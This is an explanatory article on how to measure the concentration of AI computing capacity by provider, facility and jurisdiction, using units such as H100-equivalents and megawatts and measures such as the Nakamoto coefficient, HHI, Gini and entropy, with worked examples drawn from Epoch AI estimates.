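# Measuring the concentration of frontier AI compute by provider, facility and jurisdiction

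## AI compute and the three ways of dividing it up

AI compute is the processing capacity of specialised AI chips, whether people use them for research, training new models or running finished ones. Its concentration is the degree to which a few companies, sites or governments hold most of it. Any measure of concentration starts from a list of holders and their shares. For AI compute, that list depends on choices about who counts as a holder and which unit to use.

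AI chips carry out enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of the computation an AI model needs. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google and Amazon also design their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research organisation Epoch AI. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Owners install them in data centres, where a large AI project can use hundreds of thousands at once.

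Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models, usually listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, companies that own chips and sell time on them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Google's chips therefore serve its own laboratory, its search and advertising business, and outside customers, including Anthropic, a direct rival. Epoch AI also points out that a good deal of AI compute goes to none of the top frontier developers.

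People want to measure the concentration of AI compute because of three risks. A fire, a grid failure or an attack could suddenly take away a large amount of compute. A company that holds compute could refuse it to others, or cut off a customer whose business depends on it. And a single state could set the terms on which everyone else gets access. The United States has already done this in part. According to Epoch AI, it began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules in 2023, extended them to another Nvidia chip in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year.

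### One site in Texas

Stargate Abilene is a data-centre campus in Texas. Epoch AI keeps a public directory of large AI data centres, based on satellite images, permits and knowledge of data-centre construction. In late 2026 the directory listed Oracle as Abilene's owner and put the site at 824 megawatts and just over a million H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity explained in the next part. OpenAI uses the site, and its name is in the site's title, so the compute could be attributed to either company.

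Compute can be divided by provider, the company that makes it available. At Abilene, that is Oracle if the provider is the owner. But OpenAI decides from day to day what the chips there work on, and for many purposes the user matters more than the owner. Epoch AI's ownership figures assign rented compute to the cloud company, so a million H100-equivalents at Abilene count toward Oracle's total, whereas a tally by user would add them to OpenAI's. Ownership can also be unclear. Epoch AI notes that a data-centre developer or outside investors may own part of a site through a joint venture, and that a wholly owned cluster may still be collateral for a loan. It attributes ownership without strict legal criteria and advises against using its figures for financial analysis.

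Compute can also be divided by facility, which shows how much is exposed to events at a single site, such as Abilene. If Oracle sold every chip on the Abilene campus to Microsoft, the division by provider would change but the division by facility would not. Dividing by facility still requires a rule for which buildings count as one site. The directory treats buildings as one data centre if they are near each other (usually less than about 10 km apart) and share a hardware owner or a facility operator, whether or not a network joins them. That grouping is sensible for studying a regional power cut but much too coarse for a fire in one hall.

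The third way to divide compute is by jurisdiction, meaning which state has legal authority over it. A state can have that authority because the machines are on its territory, because the company belongs to it, or because it controls the export of the chips. At Abilene, the United States has authority on all three grounds. The campus is under US and Texan law, Oracle and OpenAI are American companies, and the US government controls where advanced chips may go. Elsewhere, authority can be split between states. American cloud companies often build abroad, where the host state governs the buildings while the United States keeps authority over the company, and Chinese companies can rent compute outside China.

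The same million H100-equivalents at Abilene can be attributed to Oracle, to OpenAI, to the site or to the United States. Each chip counts once in each of the three layers (provider, facility and jurisdiction), so shares add up to 100% within a layer but are meaningless when added across layers. The provider layer can list a chip under its owner or its user, but not both, so a table that credits Abilene to both Oracle and OpenAI counts it twice.

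### What an H100-equivalent is

AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, by late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold but over 66% of the computing capacity. The H100-equivalent, or H100e, adjusts for these differences by expressing any collection of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

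Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chip counts into H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation uses numbers that each take up eight binary digits. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so each TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. If one company has 100,000 TPUv7s and another has 50,000 H100s, the first has 67% of the chips but 82% of the compute (230,000 of 280,000 H100e).

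Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations because AI companies now use them widely, both for running models and for training at the major laboratories. Choosing another number format would seldom change the results much, because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's peak speed. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, the conversion uses 16-bit performance.

Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy. It comes from specification sheets, and a chip's performance on real work can fall well short of its peak. The chip counts are uncertain too. For most of the 90% intervals in the sales data, the top is about twice the bottom, and the counts include chips that a designer has delivered but nobody has yet switched on. Each owner's share of the total may be less uncertain than its chip count. If Nvidia sold more chips than the central estimate, most of its customers probably hold more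 than their central estimates as well, and the errors partly cancel when one divides by the total. Epoch AI similarly notes that two owners' ranges can overlap even when it is fairly clear which of them has more.

### When the work is running agents

A deeper problem is that peak arithmetic performance is sometimes the wrong measure. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an index for Epoch AI that compares chips on memory and the links between them as well as on arithmetic. The index covers inference (running a finished model), particularly agentic inference, in which the model works through a long task in many steps.

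*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a workload in which each request arrives with 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of earlier material already in the chip's memory, and the model processes about 1,000 more. The index estimates how many such requests a chip can serve at once. To produce each new token, the chip must read stored results for the preceding tokens, so it moves a lot of data and does relatively little arithmetic. The size of the memory limits how many requests fit, and its speed limits how quickly they run.

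Two older Nvidia chips, the H100 and H200, show how much this matters. They have the same arithmetic speed, so each counts as exactly one H100e, but the H200 has more and faster memory and scores much higher on the new index. The iXBT article puts the GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, at 8 times an H200, while Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100. If both figures are right, an H200 is worth about three H100s for this kind of work. The GB300's peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's.

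Some of the gain comes from linking more chips together. Nexithon Technologies, a secondary source for Epoch AI's numbers, also relays a comparison of two systems with the same generation of chip. One joins 72 chips with fast links and the other joins eight, and the larger group has about 1.9 times the modelled capacity per chip. This is probably in large part because spreading a model over more chips leaves each with more free memory for requests.

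The choice between the two units changes the shares considerably. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to the chips sold so far and compared the result with peak 8-bit compute, which grew 2.6-fold over the same year. According to the iXBT article, by mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell family (the generation after the H100 and H200, including the GB300) made up about 73% of the world's agentic inference capacity but only about 50% of its peak 8-bit capacity. Google's TPUv7 accounted for about 14% of the inference total. The Blackwell shares imply that a unit of peak compute in a Blackwell chip delivers about 2.7 times as much agentic inference as a unit in the average non-Blackwell chip.

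If one company owned every Blackwell chip and a second owned all the others, they would have equal capacity in H100-equivalents, but the first would have nearly three quarters of the world's capacity for agentic inference. Real owners hold a mix of chips, so the choice of measure affects their shares less. Those who bought Nvidia's newest systems still have a larger share under the agentic inference index than in H100-equivalents, while the reverse is true for those who still run many older chips.

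The index models only one workload and ignores how mature a chip's software is. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, the Chinese Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. The shares would not change if every chip fell short by the same proportion, but there is no particular reason to expect that. The gap between the units may also grow more slowly in future. Modelled capacity increased 8-fold from the H200 to the GB300, and Epoch AI estimates an increase of about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform.

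### Megawatts

Power is the other common unit, partly because outsiders can estimate it. Satellite images show cooling equipment and permits list electrical capacity, whereas chip orders may be private. The amount of compute per watt varies widely, though. The table gives Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates of the computing capacity and rated power of six chips, with the ratio of the two in the last column.

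| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | Rated power (watts) | H100e per megawatt of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 | 400 | 370 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 400 | 790 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 | 400 | 880 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 500 | 1,350 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.00 | 700 | 1,430 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 | 380 | 2,440 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit within American export rules. Relative to an owner of H100s, an owner of H20s looks almost four times as large in megawatts as in H100-equivalents. But a ranking by power understates Google's computing capacity, because Google's TPUs are efficient.

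Whole sites also differ in how much compute they have per megawatt. In Epoch AI's directory, Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which Anthropic uses, has more power than Abilene (1,037 megawatts against 824) but less compute (818,000 H100e against 1,019,000). That is about 790 H100e per megawatt at New Carlisle and 1,240 at Abilene. Amazon's use of its own Trainium chips probably explains most of the difference.

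A megawatt figure can refer to several things. The two just given are IT power, the capacity of the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%. The 99 sites in the directory, for example, have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts in all. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, because machines stand idle or need maintenance. The rated power of the chips alone, which the table uses, is about half of what a whole data centre draws. A site with 1,000 megawatts of total capacity might have around 770 megawatts of IT power and 500 megawatts of chips. Comparing one company's figure from a press release about a building with another's from a chip count can therefore produce an error of a factor of two, even if both figures are accurate.

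Megawatts are still the natural unit for some purposes. A grid failure cuts power regardless of which chips a facility uses, and where electricity is scarcer than chips, the power supply limits how much an owner can run. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI systems, has a test that measures useful output per megawatt. It replays the recorded work of real coding agents on a system, finds how many agents the system can run at once at an acceptable speed, and divides that number by the measured power use in megawatts. A company that can buy all the chips it wants but cannot get another grid connection would care more about this result than about H100-equivalents.

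## The Nakamoto coefficient and the older measures of concentration

Once analysts have chosen a layer and a unit, they use a measure of concentration to reduce the list of shares to a single number. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of holders whose combined share exceeds a threshold, usually half. With a threshold of half, a coefficient of 3 means that the three largest holders together have a majority but the two largest do not.

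The Nakamoto coefficient comes from cryptocurrency. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, without a central bookkeeper. In Bitcoin, participants called miners compete to add entries by doing calculations, and a miner's chance of adding the next block of entries equals its share of the miners' total computing power. Anyone with more than half of that power can rewrite recent entries and spend the same coins twice. In a July 2017 post, *Quantifying Decentralization*, Srinivasan and Lee proposed counting how many participants an attacker would need to control. They named this number after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto.

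Srinivasan and Lee first tried the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 (all holders have the same) to 1 (one holder has everything), but it doesn't show how many holders there are. Suppose a cryptocurrency depends on 1,000 exchanges with a Gini coefficient of 0.8 and on 10 miners with a Gini coefficient of 0.7. The exchanges look like the weak point, yet an attacker might need to control 57 exchanges but only three miners. The Nakamoto coefficient counts the holders needed for control, so the two groups can be compared directly. Srinivasan and Lee also allowed for thresholds other than a majority, and they rated a whole system by the lowest Nakamoto coefficient among its essential parts.

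### Counting to a majority

To find the coefficient, sort the shares from largest to smallest and add them up until the total exceeds the threshold. In symbols, for shares $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_n$ and a threshold $\tau$:

$$N_\tau = \min\{k : s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k > \tau\}$$

Six hypothetical companies own 10 million H100-equivalents between them, with shares of 30, 20, 15, 15, 10 and 10%. The two largest hold exactly half, but the Nakamoto coefficient requires more than half. Adding the third brings the total to 65%, so the coefficient is 3.

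The coefficient for the same companies would be 2 with a threshold of one third and 4 with a threshold of two thirds. A blockchain's rules usually determine which threshold matters, but anyone applying the coefficient to AI compute has to argue for one.

Srinivasan and Lee set the threshold at 51%, and some later studies also require a combined share of at least 51%. In *SoK*, a review of how researchers measure blockchain decentralisation, Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025) trace this figure to the phrase "51% attack" and point out that any majority is enough. The two rules seldom give different results, but if one company had 50.5% of all compute, the coefficient would be 1 under the majority rule and 2 under the 51% rule. Anyone publishing a coefficient should therefore state which rule they used.

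### Four older measures

The top-k share, which economists call a concentration ratio, is the combined share of the k largest holders:

$$CR_k = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k$$

The top-3 share for the six companies is 65%. A top-k share is the running total of the k largest holders' shares, and the Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of holders for which that total reaches a chosen threshold.

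The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared shares:

$$HHI = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

Squaring gives large holders much more weight than small ones. With shares in per cent, the six companies have an HHI of 900 + 400 + 225 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 1,950, out of a possible 10,000. With shares as fractions of one, it is 0.195. *XRP Network and Proposal of Flow Index* (2021) shows that m holders of equal size have an index of 1/m on this fractional scale, so one divided by the index can serve as an effective number of holders. Here that number is about 5.1, which means that the six companies are, by this measure, as concentrated as roughly five equal ones.

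The Gini coefficient compares every holder with every other. If the shares are fractions that add up to one, the formula is:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |s_i - s_j|}{2n}$$

The numerator of the Gini coefficient is the sum of the gaps between all pairs of holders, counting each pair twice. For the six companies, that sum is 2.6, and dividing it by 12 gives a coefficient of 0.22.

Shannon entropy comes from information theory:

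$$H = -\sum_i s_i \log_2 s_i$$

Entropy, measured in bits, can be read as roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions a good guesser would need to identify the owner of a randomly chosen unit of compute. If one company owned everything, the entropy would be zero because there would be nothing to guess. The six companies have an entropy of 2.47 bits. Entropy has its own effective number, 2 raised to the power H, where H is the entropy in bits, which is 5.5 here. Higher entropy means less concentration, the reverse of the HHI and the Gini coefficient.

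### The bands that merger authorities use

Of these measures, only the HHI has official labels for levels of concentration. According to the Department of Justice's reference page *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, US merger authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated if its HHI is between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated above that. These bands come from merger guidelines that the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued jointly in 2023. The FTC, under a new chairman, announced in February 2025 that it would keep using the guidelines, and the page still gave the same bands in July 2026.

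According to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the authorities set the thresholds for moderate and high concentration at 1,000 and 1,800 in 1982 and kept them there until 2010. The 2010 guidelines raised them to 1,500 and 2,500, and the 2023 guidelines restored the original values. Ovezik and colleagues quote the 2010 thresholds as current. The six companies, at 1,950, are highly concentrated by today's thresholds but would be moderately concentrated by those of 2010.

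The authorities also look at how much a merger would raise the index. If two firms have shares a and b, the increase is (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. A merger between the two 15% companies would add 450 points and raise the HHI to 2,400. It would also cut the Nakamoto coefficient from 3 to 2, because the merged company and the market leader would together have 60%. A merger between the two 10% companies would leave the coefficient at 3 but add 200 points to the HHI. The authorities treat an increase of more than 100 as significant in a highly concentrated market.

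Antitrust labels such as "highly concentrated" were designed for judging competition between sellers. A stock of chips isn't a market share, and much of it never reaches a market because companies such as Google use a large part of their own compute. An HHI of 1,950 is a valid measure of how concentrated AI compute is, but applying the antitrust label to it assumes that owning chips gives companies power over prices.

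### Where the measures disagree

The table applies the measures to the six companies and to six other sets of shares, chosen to be awkward.

| Shares (%) | Nakamoto coefficient at 50% | Top-3 share | HHI | Gini | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 15, 15, 10, 10 | 3 | 65% | 1,950 | 0.22 | 2.47 |
| 51, 49 | 1 | 100% | 5,002 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 51, then 49 holders of 1 | 1 | 53% | 2,650 | 0.49 | 3.75 |
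| 50.1, 49.9 | 1 | 100% | 5,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 50, 50 | 2 | 100% | 5,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 holders of 2 | 26 | 6% | 200 | 0.00 | 5.64 |
| 30, 30, 20, 20 | 2 | 80% | 2,600 | 0.10 | 1.97 |

If one company holds 51% of compute, the Nakamoto coefficient is 1 whether the rest belongs to a single rival or to 49 rivals with 1% each. The HHI is nearly twice as high with the single rival, but the Gini coefficient is far higher with the 49 small ones because the shares are so unequal. The two cases are the same if the question is whether one company can outweigh all the others, but they differ greatly for a customer whom the majority owner has cut off. A rival with 49% might be able to take on a very large job, whereas 49 small rivals offer more choice but may not have room for it.

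In *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?*, a study of seven cryptocurrency networks, Ju, Valavi and colleagues (2025) call the holders that the coefficient counts the "Nakamoto set". They object that the coefficient contains no information about anyone outside the set. For example, the three smallest of the six companies have 35% between them, and the coefficient would still be 3 if that 35% belonged to thousands of small owners.

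Their other criticism is that the coefficient assumes a threshold at which a group gains control of the whole system. Blockchains often have one for agreeing on new blocks, but most other parts of the cryptocurrency world do not. The coefficient can also jump when a share near the threshold changes slightly. If two owners have 50.1% and 49.9%, it is 1. If 0.1 percentage points move from the larger owner to the smaller, it becomes 2, while the HHI barely changes. The jump can be much larger when the other owners are small. If one company has 50.1% and everyone else has 0.1% each, the coefficient is 1. If the company's share falls by one percentage point and the freed compute goes to new owners with 0.1% each, the coefficient becomes 11.

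Even in Bitcoin, the majority threshold is less sharp than the formula implies. In *Against the Minimum Majority Measure*, a reply to Srinivasan and Lee, Harding pointed out that a miner with less than half the computing power can also reverse a payment. The attempt costs money, but it gets cheaper as the miner's share grows. Harding therefore wanted to know whether any miner had more than 10%, or even more than 1%, which a majority count can't show.

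Both criticisms are sound, and the second matters more for AI compute, where no technical rule gives special powers to a holder of 50%. The practical response is to calculate the coefficient at several thresholds and report the shares next to it, because the coefficient can be 2 even when the largest holder has 49.9%.

### Gini and entropy

The Gini coefficient does worse than the others on this task. It is zero for both two and fifty equal holders, though their Nakamoto coefficients are 2 and 26. It would also be zero if one company owned everything and were the only one listed. The same problem arises when shares are unequal. In an example from Ju and colleagues (with a misprinted share corrected), two holders with 65 and 35% have a Gini coefficient of 0.15, as do four holders with 30, 30, 30 and 10%.

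The Gini coefficient also depends on who is counted. Ovezik and colleagues give an example of three holders with 3, 2 and 1 units, which has a coefficient of 0.22. Adding a fourth holder with nothing raises it to 0.42, although nobody's holdings have changed. Srinivasan and Lee had the same problem when measuring bitcoin ownership. Counting everyone on earth gave a coefficient above 0.99, so they counted only addresses with at least 185 bitcoins and acknowledged that this cut-off was imperfect.

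Counting only the largest holders can even reverse the trend in a Gini coefficient. Ovezik and colleagues tracked the Gini coefficient of bitcoin ownership over time, both for the 1,000 largest holders and for all holders. The two series had a rank correlation of −0.93, so one generally fell as the other rose. For AI compute, the Gini coefficient would differ greatly depending on whether the list included every company that owns a single H100 or only those with a whole data centre. The Nakamoto coefficient and the HHI would barely change, since the smallest owners add almost nothing to either.

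Ju and colleagues prefer Shannon entropy as a general measure because it rises both when there are more holders and when their shares become more even. They also argue that the HHI is hard to use when there are very many holders, because it shrinks toward zero. Converting the HHI into an effective number of holders easily solves this second problem. HHIs of 50 and 100 both look close to zero on a scale of 10,000, but they correspond to 200 and 100 equal holders, respectively.

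Entropy has its own weakness, since a long tail of small holders can conceal a majority owner. The market with one company at 51% and 49 tiny rivals has an entropy of 3.75 bits, compared with 2.47 bits for the six companies, so it is less concentrated by this measure. Yet one company holds a majority of that market, while three of the six are needed for a majority of theirs. The tiny rivals account for 87% of the entropy but less than 2% of the HHI.

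### Inferring one measure from another

*Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains* (Milad, Karakostas and colleagues, 2024) works out what values the other measures can take when one holder has a majority. Entropy can be arbitrarily high, for the reason just given. The Gini coefficient is at least about 0.5 when there are many holders, but it can be close to zero when there are only two. The HHI must be above 2,500, because the square of a share larger than 50% is already more than that. An HHI of 2,500 or less therefore implies that no single holder has a majority, so the Nakamoto coefficient at the 50% threshold is at least 2.

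An HHI over 2,500 does not imply that one holder has a majority, because several fairly large holders can also push the index that high. The Department of Justice illustrates the index with four firms that have 30, 30, 20 and 20% of a market. Their HHI is 2,600, but no firm has more than 30%, and it takes the two largest to make a majority.

An HHI above 5,000, or 0.5 with shares as fractions, means that one holder has more than half. Each squared share is at most the largest share times that holder's share, and the shares add up to 1, so the HHI can't exceed the largest share. The index leaves open whether one holder has a majority only when it is between 2,500 and 5,000.

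Milad and colleagues left coefficients above 1 for future work, but the argument for them is short. If k holders together hold more than 50%, the sum of their squared shares is smallest when the shares are equal, and even then it is more than 2,500/k. A coefficient of 2 therefore requires an HHI above 1,250, and a coefficient of 3 requires one above about 833. If a source gives only an HHI of 1,100, a reader can conclude that no two holders together have a majority.

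### When some holders are unknown

Estimates of AI compute usually name a few large owners and group the rest under "other". Calculating the coefficient for the two extreme ways of dividing this remainder still gives its lower and upper bounds.

Treating the whole remainder as one holder gives the lowest possible coefficient, since combining holders can never increase the number needed for a majority. Treating it as countless tiny holders gives an upper limit, because only the named holders then count toward the threshold. If k of them together exceed it, the coefficient cannot be higher than k, however the remainder is really divided.

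Suppose an analyst can identify only the three largest of the six companies, which hold 30, 20 and 15%, leaving 35% unattributed. The coefficient must then be 2 or 3. It is 2 if one holder has the entire remainder, because that holder and the 30% company together have 65%. If the remainder is split among tiny holders, all three named companies are needed for a majority, and the coefficient is 3.

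It may often be safe to assume that no unnamed holder is bigger than the smallest named one, because a company with more than 15% of all AI compute would be difficult to miss. The worst case is then two unnamed holders with 15% each and one with 5%. Even then, no two holders together have more than 50%, so the coefficient must be exactly 3.

The upper bound fails when the named holders' combined share doesn't reach the threshold. If the analyst knew only the 30% company, the remaining 70% could belong to a single owner, giving a coefficient of 1, or to owners with 0.1% each, giving a coefficient of 202. A range that wide mostly shows that the data are too thin to estimate the coefficient.

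We can bound the HHI in the same way. The sum of the squares of the named shares is the minimum, and adding the square of the remainder gives the maximum. With three named companies and a remainder of 35%, the index is between 1,525 and 2,750. If no unnamed holder has more than 15%, the maximum falls to 2,000.

All of this assumes that none of the remainder belongs to the named holders. If the 30% company might have acquired the other 35% through subsidiaries or resellers, it could hold 65%, and the lower bound for the coefficient drops to 1.

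### Confidence ranges from Bitcoin mining

Shares can also be wrong because they are estimates. Nobody can observe a Bitcoin miner's computing power directly, so researchers infer it from the blocks the miner has added. A miner with 20% of the power should add about 20% of the blocks, but luck can raise or lower that figure, particularly over short periods. Milad and colleagues devised a way to show how much this uncertainty affects the Nakamoto coefficient.

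Suppose four miners appear to have a majority. The method calculates how often they would add at least as many blocks as they did if their true combined power were only 50%, so that each block was like a fair coin toss. If this would happen less than 5% of the time, the data support a coefficient of 4 or less. Repeating the test for larger and smaller groups gives a range of plausible coefficients.

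Bitcoin adds about 146 blocks a day. If the top four miners added 80 of them, or 55%, that would not be convincing evidence that they held more than half the mining power, because a group with exactly half would add at least as many on about one day in seven. They would need around 84 blocks, or 57.5%, for the evidence to be convincing. Over a week, 53% of about 1,022 blocks is enough.

Milad and colleagues applied the test to Bitcoin data from 2018 to 2023. Coefficients based on a single day of data failed more than half the time, while those based on seven days passed about 80% of the time. They recommend at least a week of data. On three days in early January 2019, the usual calculation gave a coefficient of 2 for Bitcoin Cash, a smaller cryptocurrency, but the test could not rule out that one miner had a majority. Srinivasan and Lee's original figure of 5 for Bitcoin could also have been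 4.

The study also reports that the usual calculation tends to understate how concentrated mining is. However, when the test fails to confirm that the top four miners hold a majority, the coefficient could be 5, but the published code stops the range at 4. Leaving out that higher value may explain at least part of the apparent bias.

The method does not apply to analysts' estimates of chip stocks. It assumes that each block is an independent random draw, so the error shrinks as the number of blocks grows. An estimate of how many chips Microsoft owns rests instead on assumptions about prices, revenue and deliveries, and counting more chips won't correct a wrong assumption. Treating 10 million chips as 10 million blocks would give a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points on a combined share, far narrower than the intervals Epoch AI gives for its chip counts.

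The method also does not cover mistakes about who holds what, which Milad and colleagues describe as a separate source of error. The resulting errors can be much larger than sampling error. Lin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum using Multiple Metrics and Granularities*, found that Bitcoin's daily coefficient sometimes exceeded 35 in early 2019. On one unusual day, 14 January, they found two blocks that each listed more than 80 addresses, and their method had counted every address as a separate miner. Milad and colleagues grouped addresses by the organisation behind them and got a coefficient of 3 or 4 for every day in the first half of that month.

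A more suitable approach for AI compute is to vary the estimates within their stated ranges and recalculate the coefficient each time. Suppose the largest of the six companies could hold anywhere from 2.1 to 4.2 million H100-equivalents instead of exactly 3 million, while the other estimates are right. The coefficient stays at 3 at the bottom of that range but falls to 2 at the top, where the company has 37.5% of a larger total and the two largest companies together have 55%. Errors shared by all six estimates would largely cancel in the shares, so varying each company's estimate independently may make the coefficient look less certain than it is.

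## What share of compute would count as control

A blockchain's rules set the threshold for the Nakamoto coefficient. In Bitcoin, for example, it is a majority of the mining power. In many networks where participants vote in proportion to the tokens they have locked up (their stake), a little over a third of the stake is enough to stop the rest from agreeing on new blocks. AI compute has no such rules, so anyone who calculates the coefficient for it has to say what a group of holders could do once it passed the threshold.

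The argument for using the coefficient on AI compute has three premises: a holder's power grows with its share, some share is decisive, and a coalition is harder to form if it needs more members. All three are roughly true of blockchains, but each faces a serious objection when applied to AI compute.

### Does more compute mean more power?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute might give its holders power. The general performance of AI models improves predictably with the compute that goes into them. Chips are also physical objects, so their owner can keep others from using them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* adds that the link between training compute and capability has held for over a decade, though nobody knows whether it will continue.

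One objection is that compute alone does not determine capabilities, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. They add that some specialised systems do impressive things with far less compute than frontier models use. Developers also differ in how much they get out of each chip. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes an employee of the AI testing organisation METR who, speaking personally, thought this much better than looking only at compute. The employee reasoned that a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

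However, an efficiency gain that every company adopts leaves their relative positions unchanged, and the largest holders are well placed to adopt one quickly. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, expect the big companies to adopt even methods that outsiders develop to compete with them. Shares of compute are misleading when some companies use their chips more efficiently than others. The six hypothetical companies in the previous section have 30, 20, 15, 15, 10 and 10% of the compute. If the 20% company gets twice as much out of each chip as the others, it and the 30% company have 58% of the effective total, and the coefficient falls from 3 to 2.

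The premise is safest for questions about supply, because a cloud company can cut off a customer regardless of how good its own researchers are.

### Is any share decisive?

Ju and colleagues criticize the coefficient for assuming a threshold that many systems don't have. Their criticism applies fully to AI compute, because a company with 51% of it can't delete its rivals' models or stop their chips from running.

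Thresholds vary even among blockchains. *From Concept to Measurement* (2025), a survey of blockchain measures, makes the threshold depend on the network and the attack. *Advancing Blockchain Scalability* (2024) applies a threshold of one third to the countries that host a network's computers. If 13 computers are in 13 different countries, it takes five countries to pass that threshold, so the coefficient is 5. If each country may host two computers, the coefficient can fall to 3.

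A holder of AI compute may also gain influence long before it has a majority. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that if a continent owned a "meaningful share" of the world's compute, foreign companies and governments would hesitate to restrict its access to AI. This is an argument about deterrence, which depends on how much damage the holder could do in return.

The best reply is to make the threshold part of the question. "How few companies hold half of all AI compute?" has a definite answer even if nothing special happens at half. The coefficient can then still describe how compute is spread, but it can't show that passing the threshold amounts to control. Anyone who claims that it does has to name a threshold with real consequences.

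### Are larger coalitions harder to form?

*From Concept to Measurement* interprets a higher coefficient as meaning that more participants would have to collude. That seems reasonable, since each additional participant could refuse, leak the plan or hold out for a better deal. Sastry and colleagues discuss a safeguard based on the same idea, requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run could go ahead.

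But separate holders may not be independent. Ju and colleagues recall the theft of over $625 million from the Ronin blockchain in March 2022, when hackers used a single vulnerability to take over five of its validators, a majority. Companies that hold AI compute may likewise share investors, suppliers or a government.

Rivals also cooperate when it is profitable. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Pooling compute is also becoming technically easier. Kryś and colleagues describe training methods that reduce the data sites must exchange, often by a factor of 500, so several holders could contribute to one training run without moving their chips. As of 2025, though, the models startups had trained this way over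 ordinary internet connections were small, with around 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

These objections all imply that the coefficient may overstate how many independent decisions a coalition needs, since links between holders can reduce that number but can't raise it. A coefficient of 5 therefore means that five or fewer decisions would be enough. A low coefficient is still cause for concern, but someone has to check how the holders are connected before a high one offers much reassurance.

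### A range of thresholds

Calculating the coefficient at thresholds from 10 to 90% gives a curve instead of a single number. The curve still depends on which stock of compute counts as 100%.

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 give several totals against which a share of compute could be measured. Chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100e, but some of those chips were not yet running. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e were in operation, and if it takes two quarters, about 12 million. The median estimates of the compute used by five frontier developers, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), add up to 6.1 million H100e.

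The table shows how many of the five developers it takes to exceed each threshold. A dash means all five together fall short. The coefficients are new calculations from Epoch AI's December 2025 medians, not figures that Epoch AI has published.

| Reference total (H100e) | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the five developers (6.1 million) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
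| In operation, two-quarter delay (12 million) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | – | – | – |
| In operation, one-quarter delay (16 million) | 1 | 2 | 4 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sold (20 million) | 2 | 3 | 5 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

At a threshold of 50%, the coefficient is 2 if the total includes only the five developers' compute, but 5 if the total is 12 million H100e. If the total is 16 or 20 million, the five together don't have a majority. Nobody's holdings change between these cases. A headline such as "two companies control most AI compute" could therefore be true of the compute that frontier developers use but false of AI compute as a whole.

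The last three rows give upper limits, because fewer holders might be enough if another user, such as a research group inside Microsoft or Amazon, had more compute than some of the five. The medians are also uncertain, and small errors could change some entries. The four largest developers have 89.96% of the five's total, so a tiny correction would change the last entry in the first row from 5 to 4. The 5 in the second row is nearly as sensitive, because the five developers have only 51% of 12 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks they probably had less than half of the world's operating compute.

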